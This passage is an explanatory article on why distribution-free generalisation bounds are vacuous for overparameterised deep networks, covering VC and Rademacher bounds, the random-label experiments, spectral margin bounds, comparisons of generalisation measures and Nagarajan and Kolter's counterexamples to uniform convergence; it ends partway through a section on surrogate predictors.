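# Why strong generalisation bounds for deep networks may apply only when the training data is well structured

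## What does a generalisation bound promise, and what makes data structured?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training data. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved such theorems since about 1970, and for simple models the limits are often informative. Deep neural networks are harder because they are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough adjustable numbers to fit their training data in many different ways, even when the labels are random. A theorem that gives the same limit for every dataset must also hold for random labels, so its limit is too loose to be useful for these networks. Stronger theorems either assume that the data is well behaved or give a small limit only when it is.

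### Errors, samples and training

Suppose we fit a classifier to n labelled photographs of cats and dogs, called the training set. Its training error is the share of those photographs it mislabels. Its new-data error, which we can't observe directly, is the probability that it mislabels a new photograph from the same source. The generalisation gap is the new-data error minus the training error, so a classifier with 1% training error and 6% new-data error has a gap of five percentage points.

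Theorists take "the same source" to mean that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives weather forecasting as a case where this holds only roughly, because consecutive days resemble one another, though days far apart are nearly independent.

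A learning method has a hypothesis class, the set of functions it could output. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and its parameters (also called weights) fix the details of that arithmetic. Each possible setting of the parameters gives one function, and together these functions make up the network design's hypothesis class. Gradient descent is the usual way to choose one of them. It starts from random parameters and uses a smooth score called the loss to measure how badly the network fits the training set. It then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. Gradient descent never uses the new-data error, so a low new-data error needs an explanation.

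### The simplest bound

Suppose first that somebody fixes a single function f before collecting any data. Each example is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability equal to the new-data error of f, and the training error is the share of wrongs in n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the chance that this share comes out misleadingly low:

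Pr[new-data error − training error ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 examples, the chance that the training error flatters f by five points or more is at most e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to a learned function, because it requires f to be fixed before the sample is drawn, and learning uses the sample to choose f. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, gives the example of a function that stores the training set, returns the stored label for any training input, and returns 17 for every other input. Its training error is zero, but if inputs practically never repeat, its error on new data is 100%.

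The standard repair covers every function the method might have chosen. For a finite hypothesis class H with |H| members, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each member separately. The union bound, which is the elementary fact that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances, then gives a probability of at most |H|·e^(−2nε²) that any member at all has a gap of ε or more. Set this equal to a small failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in H satisfies

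generalisation gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The limit holds whichever function the method picks and however it uses the data to pick it. It depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 0.55 points for a single function fixed in advance and 1 point for a thousand candidates.

A neural network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so it has far more than a thousand candidates. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 and taking the square root gives a bound of about 15. The theorem still holds for this network, but an error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

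Bringing the limit down to ten points would take about 1.1 billion training examples or, with 50,000 examples, a class small enough to specify in about 1,440 bits, the content of some 45 parameters. Large networks often reach zero training error, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves a sharper version of the bound for that case. A function with new-data error ε has a chance of at most e^(−εn) of getting n examples right, so the limit on its error becomes (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, with no square root. This is a large improvement when the class is small, but for the million-parameter network it gives a worse limit, about 444, because removing the square root from a number above 1 makes the result larger.

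### Why a test set is not enough

Practitioners can find out how well a classifier works much more easily by holding back some labelled examples, training without them, and then counting the classifier's mistakes on them. Because the classifier is fixed before it is tested on these examples, the argument for a single function applies to it. In Langford's two-sided version, the measured error differs from the true error by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) with probability 1 − δ, where m is the number of held-out examples. For m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, this is about 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds for every distribution and for a network of any size, provided that the examples are independent and were not used to choose the classifier.

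Small test sets give less precise estimates. In Langford's example, a classifier makes 38 mistakes on 100 examples, and the formula gives a 90% confidence interval of 26% to 50% for its true error. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution narrows this only to between 30% and 47%. But with thousands of examples the method is hard to improve on. Forsyth concludes in *A Little Learning Theory*, a textbook chapter, that held-out error predicts performance very well, while bounds computed from training error are "far too loose to have any practical significance".

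Theorists still prove bounds because they want to explain a network's error as well as measure it. The same network, trained on the same number of examples, typically makes more mistakes on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) than on MNIST (handwritten digits), and more still when someone corrupts the labels. Test scores would show this ordering but not the reason for it. According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020), a good theory should predict how error changes with the complexity of the data, the size of the training set, the network design and the training algorithm. Its predictions should also be rigorous, feasible to compute and tight, meaning close to the true error. The finite-class bound is rigorous and easy to compute, but it ignores the complexity of the data, so it would be 15 whether the labels were correct or scrambled.

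### Measuring classes too large to count

The finite-class bound is the simplest instance of uniform convergence, the property that training error and new-data error are close for every function in a class at once. A class of a thousand functions fixed in advance has this property once n is reasonably large. The class of all functions never has it, because for any training set it contains Telgarsky's memoriser. Telgarsky calls the approach "brute-force" because it bounds the gap between the two errors even for functions the training method would never choose, in order to bound it for the one chosen. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) makes the same observation about deep networks, where training visits only a small part of the parameter space, and which part depends on the data.

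Counting functions is also a crude measure, and it is impossible when the class is infinite. The relevant quantity is capacity, which is how many different labellings the functions can fit. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points on which a class can produce every possible labelling. For example, a straight line can divide a plane into a positive and a negative side. Three points that do not lie on one line have eight possible labellings, and some line produces each of them. For any four points, at least one of the sixteen labellings cannot be produced by a line. So the VC dimension of lines in the plane is three, although there are infinitely many lines.

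A finite VC dimension makes a bound possible for an infinite class because it limits how many labellings the class can produce on larger sets of points. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that on 100 points, a class of VC dimension three can produce at most 166,751 labellings out of about 10^30. A count of labellings can then replace |H| in the argument for finite classes, with some extra care because the labellings depend on the sample. The resulting limit on the gap is of order √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n) for a class of VC dimension d. The dimension often grows with the number of parameters, but not always. Zhao cites the functions that output the sign of sin(ax), which have the single parameter a and infinite VC dimension, since a wave of high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably chosen points.

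Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels on the actual training inputs, whereas VC dimension depends on the worst set of points anyone could choose. Each of the n training inputs gets a label of +1 or −1 from a fair coin toss. The function in the class that agrees best with these labels is scored by the average product of its output and the label, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The Rademacher complexity of the class on that sample is the average of this best score over all possible outcomes of the coin tosses. A class with one function scores 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of signs scores 1. A class containing only "always +1" and "always −1" scores about 0.08 on 100 points, because the tosses rarely split exactly evenly and one of the two constants then matches slightly more than half the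 labels.

For classifiers that output +1 or −1, the theorem in Telgarsky's notes implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap of every function in the class is at most the Rademacher complexity of the class plus 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n). If the class can match any random labels on the sample, its Rademacher complexity is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Experiments in which large networks fit random labels perfectly therefore suggest that Rademacher complexity also gives vacuous bounds for these networks.

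### Three ways a bound can depend on data

When people compare bounds, they can easily confuse whether a bound holds, meaning its assumptions are true in the case at hand, with whether the number it gives is small. Bounds differ in where the data enters, and this affects their validity and their size differently.

Some bounds, such as the finite-class bound and the VC bound, have a fixed value that is valid for every distribution, provided the examples are independent. This value depends only on the hypothesis class, n and δ, so we can calculate it before seeing any examples, and it is no smaller when the data is well structured.

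Other theorems also hold for every distribution, but the value of the bound is computed from the sample or the trained network. Theorists call these data-dependent bounds, and the Rademacher bound is one of them. Such a bound still holds on badly structured data, but it is large there, while on other data it may be small. Valle-Pérez and Louis point out that Rademacher complexity depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, which are replaced by coin tosses. For a given class of functions, it is therefore the same whether the real labels are correct or corrupted. Bounds that also use the labels, or the particular network that training produced, can reflect this difference.

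Distribution-dependent bounds also assume something about the source of the data, for instance that cat pictures and dog pictures form two clusters at least a certain distance apart. With such an assumption, they can guarantee a low error before anyone has collected a sample. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds, and the user may be unable to tell from the data. Some of these assumptions are very mild. For example, the sharper bound for zero training error relies on realisability, the condition that the method can always fit its training data perfectly. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that for a method that can express any function and always fits its sample, this requires only that each input has one definite label.

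### What counts as structure

Structured data has regularities that a learner can use. The term covers several properties, and if a theorem relies on one of them, the others may not help.

- **Labels predictable from inputs.** A rule connects what is in the photograph to the word "cat". Having one definite label for each input is too weak a condition to capture this. If someone assigns labels to 50,000 photographs by coin toss and never changes them, each photograph has a definite label, but the labels of 49,999 of them are no help with the last. A useful condition has to say something about how simple or smooth the rule is.

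- **Low-dimensional inputs.** An MNIST digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so it is formally a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Almost all points in that space look like static. Handwritten digits vary in a much smaller number of ways, such as slant, stroke width and the size of a loop, and so they lie on or near a thin curved surface inside the larger space. The labels can have a low-dimensional character too, if they depend on only a few combinations of the input coordinates. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) cites several studies in which networks trained by gradient descent learn such low-dimensional features efficiently and outperform methods whose features are fixed in advance.

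- **A few dominant directions of variation.** Here the inputs may spread into every dimension, but most of the spread lies along a handful of straight directions and the rest is slight. This is a different property from low dimension. A curve that winds through all 784 dimensions has dimension one and may have no dominant direction, while a cloud shaped like a long cigar has an obvious dominant direction and is still full-dimensional.

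- **Low entropy.** Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random draw. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08. For learning, the draw that matters is often that of the labelling rule itself. If the rules likely to arise in some domain are few, or if a few of them are far likelier than the rest, then picking out the right one takes little information, and a modest sample can supply it. Bounds based on description length build on this idea.

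A dataset's inputs can be structured even when no rule links them to their labels, as with photographs whose labels have been randomly shuffled. A simple rule can also determine the labels when the inputs are pure noise.

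## Why must a bound that ignores the data be weak?

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on photographs with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted these labels almost perfectly, so any bound that ignores the labels must also hold for networks trained on random ones.

### Networks that fit random labels

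Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two image classifiers built from filters that slide across the picture, and two multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. All four networks had more than 24 parameters per training image. The team trained each network once on the true labels and once on random ones, with the same settings. All four reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The other results, without regularisation, were as follows.

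| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With ten classes, guessing gives a test accuracy of 10%, and no method can do better on random labels. The networks took longer to fit random labels than true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

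In other experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the true labels but changed the images. They applied one random rearrangement of pixels to every image, then a different rearrangement to each image, and then replaced the images with Gaussian noise, meaning random pixel values with the same mean and variance as the originals. The networks still fitted the training set. Once training was under way, they fitted noise images faster than real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

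The experimenters also varied the amount of label noise, giving each label probability p of being replaced by a random class. Inception fitted the training set perfectly at every value of p, but its test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. So the network learned whatever regularity remained in the labels and memorised the rest.

ImageNet is a much harder test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as the 0.1% expected from guessing.

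Networks can still generalise without regularisation, the general name for changes to training that discourage complicated functions, so a defender of the classical theory cannot give it all the credit. Three common kinds are weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, Inception scored 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.84% to 59.80% without the three regularisers, but remained far above guessing. Even with dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

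AlexNet was an exception, because it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay. But weight decay raised its test accuracy on true labels by only 1.3 points, so even a regulariser that prevented memorisation accounted for little of the network's accuracy on real data.

### From random labels to a vacuous bound

These results suggest that the networks' Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1, where the Rademacher bound is vacuous. A class that produces every labelling of 50,000 points has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so with 50,000 examples the VC bound is vacuous too, because its limit on the gap is of order 1. The experiments tried only a few of the vast number of possible labellings, but a class that couldn't fit a sizeable share of the possible labellings would probably have failed on one of those tried.

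Zhang and colleagues also proved that a fairly small network, with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights, can fit any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions. The construction projects the points onto a line on which no two of them coincide. It then adds up n hinge functions, one for each point. Each hinge is zero up to a threshold just before its point and follows a straight line after it. The slope of the leftmost hinge sets the output at the leftmost point. Each later hinge is zero at the points already fitted, so its slope can set the output at its own point without changing theirs.

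For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, 102,352 weights are enough, less than a tenth of the smallest network in the table. But the construction needs one hidden unit per training example, and the perceptrons in the experiments had 512 units per layer, so the evidence for those networks comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

### Counting only what training can reach

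Gradient descent never reaches most of the functions a network could represent, so one might hope to apply the classical bounds to the smaller set it does reach. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 reissue of the original paper with a survey of later work, calls the size of this set "effective capacity".

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this reply fails. If the reachable set were simple, training error and error on new data would be close for every function in it. With random labels, the error on new data must be about 90%, so the training error would also have to be high. In the experiments it was nearly zero. The set of functions that training can reach across all possible labellings is therefore not simple. The functions it reaches on true labels alone could still form a much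 simpler set, which the experiment does not test.

The same conclusion follows without any measure of capacity. Fix the network design, the training procedure, the number of examples and the failure probability δ. Let B be a limit on the generalisation gap that depends only on these and holds for every distribution. Suppose a distribution gives each image a label chosen uniformly from the ten classes. Every function then has a new-data error of 90%, and Inception reaches zero training error, so B must be at least 0.9. The same B applies to the true labels, where Inception's gap was only about 14 points. At best, it guarantees an error of no more than 90% there, which guessing already achieves.

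Letting B depend on the images as well does not help, because both datasets contain the same images. Uniform stability measures how much a trained model's loss can change when one training example is replaced. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer had used it to bound the gap for networks trained for few steps, but it is a worst case over all datasets, so it too is the same for true and random labels. The 2021 reissue of the random-label paper turns this into a general test, which is to compute any proposed measure of generalisation on both natural and randomised data. If the values agree, the measure cannot explain why the network generalises from the natural data but not from the randomised data.

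More data does not remove the difficulty. Sterkenburg and colleagues present Mikhail Belkin's argument for this. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier has an error rate of q. A function with zero training error then has a gap of at least q, however large the training set. If someone replaces half of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, q is 45%, because one in ten replacements is correct. A limit on the gap that is useful for clean labels must therefore grow as the labels get noisier.

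### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learning method, however clever, can do well on every labelling. A domain of four inputs, A, B, C and D, is enough to show why. Each input can have the label + or −, so there are sixteen possible rules. The training set contains A with the label + and B with the label −. Four of the rules agree with it, and they differ only on C and D.

| True labels of C and D | Mistakes if the learner predicts +, + | Mistakes if the learner predicts +, − |
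|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0 | 1 |
| +, − | 1 | 0 |
| −, + | 1 | 2 |
| −, − | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two predictions also average one mistake in two. If the labels for A and B were changed, four rules would still fit them and the averages would be the same. Averaged over all sixteen rules, then, every learner is wrong on exactly half of the unseen inputs, whether it uses gradient descent, copies the nearest training example or follows any other method. So for every learner, some rule makes it wrong on at least half of those inputs. In image classification, the training set covers almost none of the possible images, so nearly all of the error is on unseen inputs.

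The theorem concerns error on new data, and Valle-Pérez and Louis note that a distribution-free bound can still guarantee a small gap between that error and training error. Given enough examples, a learner that always answers + has a small gap on every distribution, because its training error is high whenever its new-data error is. But if a network always reaches zero training error, its gap equals its new-data error, so its average gap over all labellings is no smaller than the error rate of random guessing.

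### What the argument leaves open

These results are consistent with the success of deep learning. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that the classical theorems have the form "if capacity is small, the gap is small", which implies nothing about the gap when capacity is large. They give the example of an algorithm that could output any function but happens to output a nearly perfect one. Its class has enormous capacity, yet its gap is close to zero. No-free-lunch theorems prove that a bad distribution exists for each algorithm, but the distribution behind CIFAR-10 need not be one of them. The average in the four-input example counts every rule equally, and on a large domain nearly all rules look random.

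The argument rules out any useful bound that has the same value for true and random labels. It does not rule out data-dependent bounds that use the labels or the trained network. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Belkin raised this reservation about the random-label experiments, citing margin bounds, which depend on how confidently the trained model classifies its examples. The original 2016 paper ruled out "all of VC-dimension, Rademacher complexity, and uniform stability" as explanations, but the 2021 reissue softened this to "several standard generalization bounds".

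### The dispute over how much the experiments undid

In *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, Lawrence Chan recalled that theorists were cautiously optimistic in early 2016. They expected to find the sense in which trained networks are simple and to derive practical bounds from it. Chan argued that the random-label experiments ended this hope, at least for complexity measures that depend only on the hypothesis class and on data-independent properties of the algorithm. When a reader asked what results would have favoured the VC theory instead, Chan answered that random labels might have needed, say, a hundred times more training steps, or the networks might have failed to fit them at all on datasets of the size they can learn from. By Chan's reading of the random-label paper, random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as true labels.

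Another commenter objected that the experiments do not rule out existing tools such as nonuniform learning, which a standard 2014 textbook covers. This approach divides a large class of functions in advance into subclasses of increasing complexity, and the bound for a trained function depends on its subclass. Training a network on true labels might produce a function in a simple subclass, while training the same network on random labels might produce one in a complex subclass. On this view, the experiments showed only that theorists had not yet found the right measure of complexity.

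The objection is logically correct, but it doesn't supply a measure that is small for networks trained on real data, and finding one is hard. Zhang and colleagues had tested an obvious candidate, the norm (overall size) of the weights, on a linear method that fits MNIST exactly. Preprocessing the images halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390, so the solution with the smaller norm had the larger error.

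Dmitry Vaintrob, another participant, questioned why the failure of VC dimension should matter so much. Newer theories describe very wide networks directly and have their own accounts of generalisation, some of them tied to properties of the data. Chan had recently reviewed a paper in this spirit, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), and had doubted the stronger forms of its thesis. A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan conceded that one line of this work, mean-field theory, had made cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. But Chan wrote that it addresses different questions, and that the random-label results "remain genuinely damning" for older work on uniform convergence and PAC-Bayes bounds.

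The random-label argument supports that verdict for uniform convergence over everything a network can learn, but not for PAC-Bayes bounds. PAC-Bayes bounds get looser the further a trained model departs from a preference over models fixed before seeing the data, and that distance can differ between true and random labels. Chan's case against them depends on a further result, published by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter in 2019. Chan's sequel, *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, presents this result as the final blow to data-dependent bounds.

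## Does measuring the trained network solve the problem?

Training on random labels produces different weights from training on true ones, so a bound computed from the trained weights can differ between the two cases. Theorists proved many such bounds in the years after the random-label experiments. The best-known ones are larger for random labels, but they are also far above 1 for true labels, and in some experiments they grow as the training set grows. Theorists have since found very regular datasets on which uniform convergence, the usual method of proof, cannot give a useful bound.

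### Norms and margins

A network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The product of all the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change with the input, provided that the operations between the layers don't increase the distance between vectors.

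Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, combined these two quantities. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every margin level γ > 0 satisfy

new-data error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + ‖X‖·R / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ) / n)

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. If the inputs all have roughly the same length, ‖X‖ grows as √n, so the middle term shrinks as 1/√n for as long as R/γ stays constant. R is the spectral complexity of a network with L layers:

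R = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s_L) · ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The first factor is the product of the spectral norms sᵢ. The second corrects for how much of each matrix is in use. For layer i, bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors, after subtracting a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as zero, from the layer's weight matrix. The number of parameters appears only inside logarithms, but depth matters a great deal. If every layer has spectral norm 2, the product is 32 for five layers and 1,024 for ten.

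The margin means little until we divide it by R, because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any predictions. With a zero reference matrix, this doubling also doubles R, so the ratio stays the same. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, but after normalisation the margins for random labels were clearly smaller.

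Suppose two training images lie a distance r apart, have different labels, and both have margin at least γ. Between them, the difference between the two classes' scores must change by at least 2γ. The product of the spectral norms is then at least √2·γ/r, so R/γ is at least √2/r. Similar photographs usually share a true label, so r is fairly large for photographs with different labels. When labels are drawn at random from ten classes, 90% of pairs have different labels, even among the most similar images, so r is small and the bound must be large. The theorem holds for any distribution, but the bound can be small only if differently labelled inputs are well separated.

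The normalised margins also reflected how hard real datasets were to classify. They were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's but divided into 100 classes, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels, consistent with the network's high test error on CIFAR-100. But the theorem takes the trained network as given, and Bartlett and colleagues left open why stochastic gradient descent should find networks with large normalised margins.

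### Comparing measures across thousands of networks

Telling networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones is a coarse test. A good measure should also rank networks trained on the same true labels by how well they generalise. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures this way on over 10,000 image classifiers. The main experiment varied seven settings, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, with three values each, which gave 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to nearly the same training loss.

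They scored each measure by its Kendall rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is 1 if the measure and the gap rank the networks in the same order, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Spectral complexity bound | −0.537 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 |
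| Sharpness | 0.400 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.484 |
| The true gap plus random noise of two points | 0.714 |

The spectral measure did worst of these, correlating negatively with the generalisation gap for all seven settings. Depth was the clearest case, with a correlation of −0.908. Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, while the product of spectral norms tends to grow with each added layer. So a measure can correctly separate true from random labels and still rank networks trained on true labels in nearly the reverse order.

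Sharpness measures did best at ranking networks by how well they generalise. They measure how small a change to the weights can raise the training error above 10%, and they are related to PAC-Bayes bounds. The ranking doesn't take the size of the bounds into account, and Jiang and colleagues noted that almost all existing bounds were vacuous on current tasks.

Averages over many networks can hide failures, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked for each measure's worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They compared pairs of settings that differed in only one respect, such as a depth of two against a depth of three, and checked whether each of 24 measures correctly predicted if the generalisation gap would grow or shrink. Across 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs, every measure was wrong every time for at least one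 pair of settings.

Most measures handled changes in training-set size well. Changes in depth were difficult for all of them, though some PAC-Bayes measures succeeded in many cases. Changes in width were also difficult, partly because they rarely had a measurable effect, since only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a change in the gap larger than the noise. Such tests may be too strict for a measure with a limited purpose, but they rule out each of the 24 as a general account of why some networks generalise better than others. More recently, *Position* (2025) argued that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

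### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound that is too large by a constant factor might still show the right trend. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked the most basic trend, that more data should help. They trained five-layer networks, with 1,024 units per layer, on 128 to 32,768 MNIST digits, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training when 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data would be comparable.

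The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples. Over the same range, the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a related PAC-Bayes bound grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 256 times as much data cuts the error to about an eleventh and multiplies the bounds by at least about 43. The plotted bounds reached tens of thousands and more, although a bound on the error is vacuous once it reaches 1.

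The growth came from the weights. As n increased, their distance from the starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. Dividing by √n was not enough to offset this. A crude bound based on counting parameters shrinks as 1/√n, so replacing the parameter count with norms made the bound's dependence on n worse.

Replacing the fixed margin of 10 with the median margin, which grows with n, did not fix the bounds. They still grew as n^0.48, and half the training examples then counted as errors. Measuring distance from a better centre than the starting weights did not work either. Networks that began from the same weights and trained on separate samples also ended up further apart as n grew, so no single centre was close to all of them. The bounds improved with larger batches, so the growth is not universal. But smaller batches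 slightly lowered the true error while raising the bounds by a couple of orders of magnitude.

### A simple problem where uniform convergence fails

Better norms might have fixed these particular bounds. To find out whether the difficulty was more fundamental, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem simple enough to solve by hand. Each input has two blocks of coordinates. The first block has K coordinates and carries the signal 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second block has D coordinates of Gaussian noise, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32. The labels contain no errors, and a flat boundary in the first block separates the two classes perfectly.

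The classifier is linear and predicts the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two blocks. Its weights start at zero. Training takes one gradient step per example, which adds y times the input to the weights. After training, w₁ = 2nu, which points along the signal, and w₂ is the sum of all the training noise blocks, each multiplied by its label.

Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000. The prediction is correct when y times the output is positive, and this product splits into a part from each block.

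| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise block negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The signal part is always 2nu·2u = 4n‖u‖² = 4. Fresh noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise stored in w₂, so the noise part for a new example has a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), which is 1 here. An error requires the noise part to be four standard deviations against the signal, which happens about three times in 100,000. On a training example, the stored noise includes that example's own noise block, which adds the block's squared length, about 32. Negating the block changes the +32 to −32, which outweighs the signal. The classifier is therefore almost perfect on new data and wrong on every example in the flipped-noise dataset.

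The flipped dataset matters because someone collecting 1,000 examples would be just as likely to draw it as the original. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after a change of sign.

A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and new-data error in both directions. To prove one, a theorist may first set aside an unlucky fraction δ of all possible training sets. The bound must then hold for every classifier in the class on every remaining training set. Nagarajan and Kolter used the smallest possible class, which contains only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining sets. Flipped datasets are as probable as the originals, so the theorist cannot set them all aside. If δ is at most 1/4 and D is large enough, some training set S remains together with its flipped version S′, and the classifier trained on S has a new-data error of at most ε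 but misclassifies every example in S′. The bound must hold for this classifier on S′, so it must be at least 1 − ε.

Describing the weights more cleverly cannot avoid this, because the class already contains only classifiers that training produces. Known norm bounds do no better. In this example, the weights have length 6√n and the training margin is about 36, so the standard margin bound for linear classifiers is about 0.94, ignoring constants, however large n is.

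The rule linking inputs to labels is very simple, but the inputs are not low-dimensional, because the noise fills all D coordinates, and training stores that noise in the weights. A simple rule is therefore enough for good generalisation here, but not enough for this method of proof to work. In another example, which uses a very wide network with exponential activations, the number of noise coordinates needs to grow only as the logarithm of n for the method to fail.

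Nagarajan and Kolter point out a gap in their theorem. On S′ the classifier's sample error is far above its true error, which is the harmless direction, so a purely one-sided bound could ignore it. Existing techniques, however, bound both directions. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated as one-sided, but Nagarajan and Kolter proved that these are also nearly vacuous in their examples, at least for a single trained network without added randomness. This supports Chan's verdict on PAC-Bayes bounds, but only for those examples.

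### Two spheres and a neural network

The linear example uses a single pass of training and a noise block designed to produce the effect. Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in an ordinarily trained network. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and labelled each point by its sphere. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on about 4,000 to 65,000 of these points, until 99% of them had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5), where n is the number of training points.

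To build the bad dataset, the experimenters moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. Because the points are uniform on each sphere, the new dataset has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in it, even when trained on about 60,000 points. Plots of two-dimensional slices showed why. The decision boundary mostly ran between the spheres near random test points, as it should, but near a training point it bulged far enough to take in the nearest part of the other sphere.

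This part of the argument is based on experiment, since nobody derived the trained network's weights. From the experimental results, Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions around the training points. The distortions rarely affect new examples, but they are enough to make uniform convergence fail.

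Nagarajan's later *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets uniform convergence aside and estimates test error from unlabelled data. When two copies of a network are trained in separate runs, the share of new inputs on which they disagree closely matches their test error. This measures test error well, but like a test set it needs fresh data.

### Proving the bound for a simpler stand-in

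Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the method can still do part of the work if theorists apply it to a different predictor. Let h be the trained classifier and Q a simpler stand-in, which they call a surrogate. On average over training sets, the gap of h is the sum of three terms:

- the new-data error of h minus that of Q
- the generalisation gap of Q
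- the training error of Q minus that of h

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle term. The stand-in may fit the training set a little worse than h does, and the third term accounts for this.

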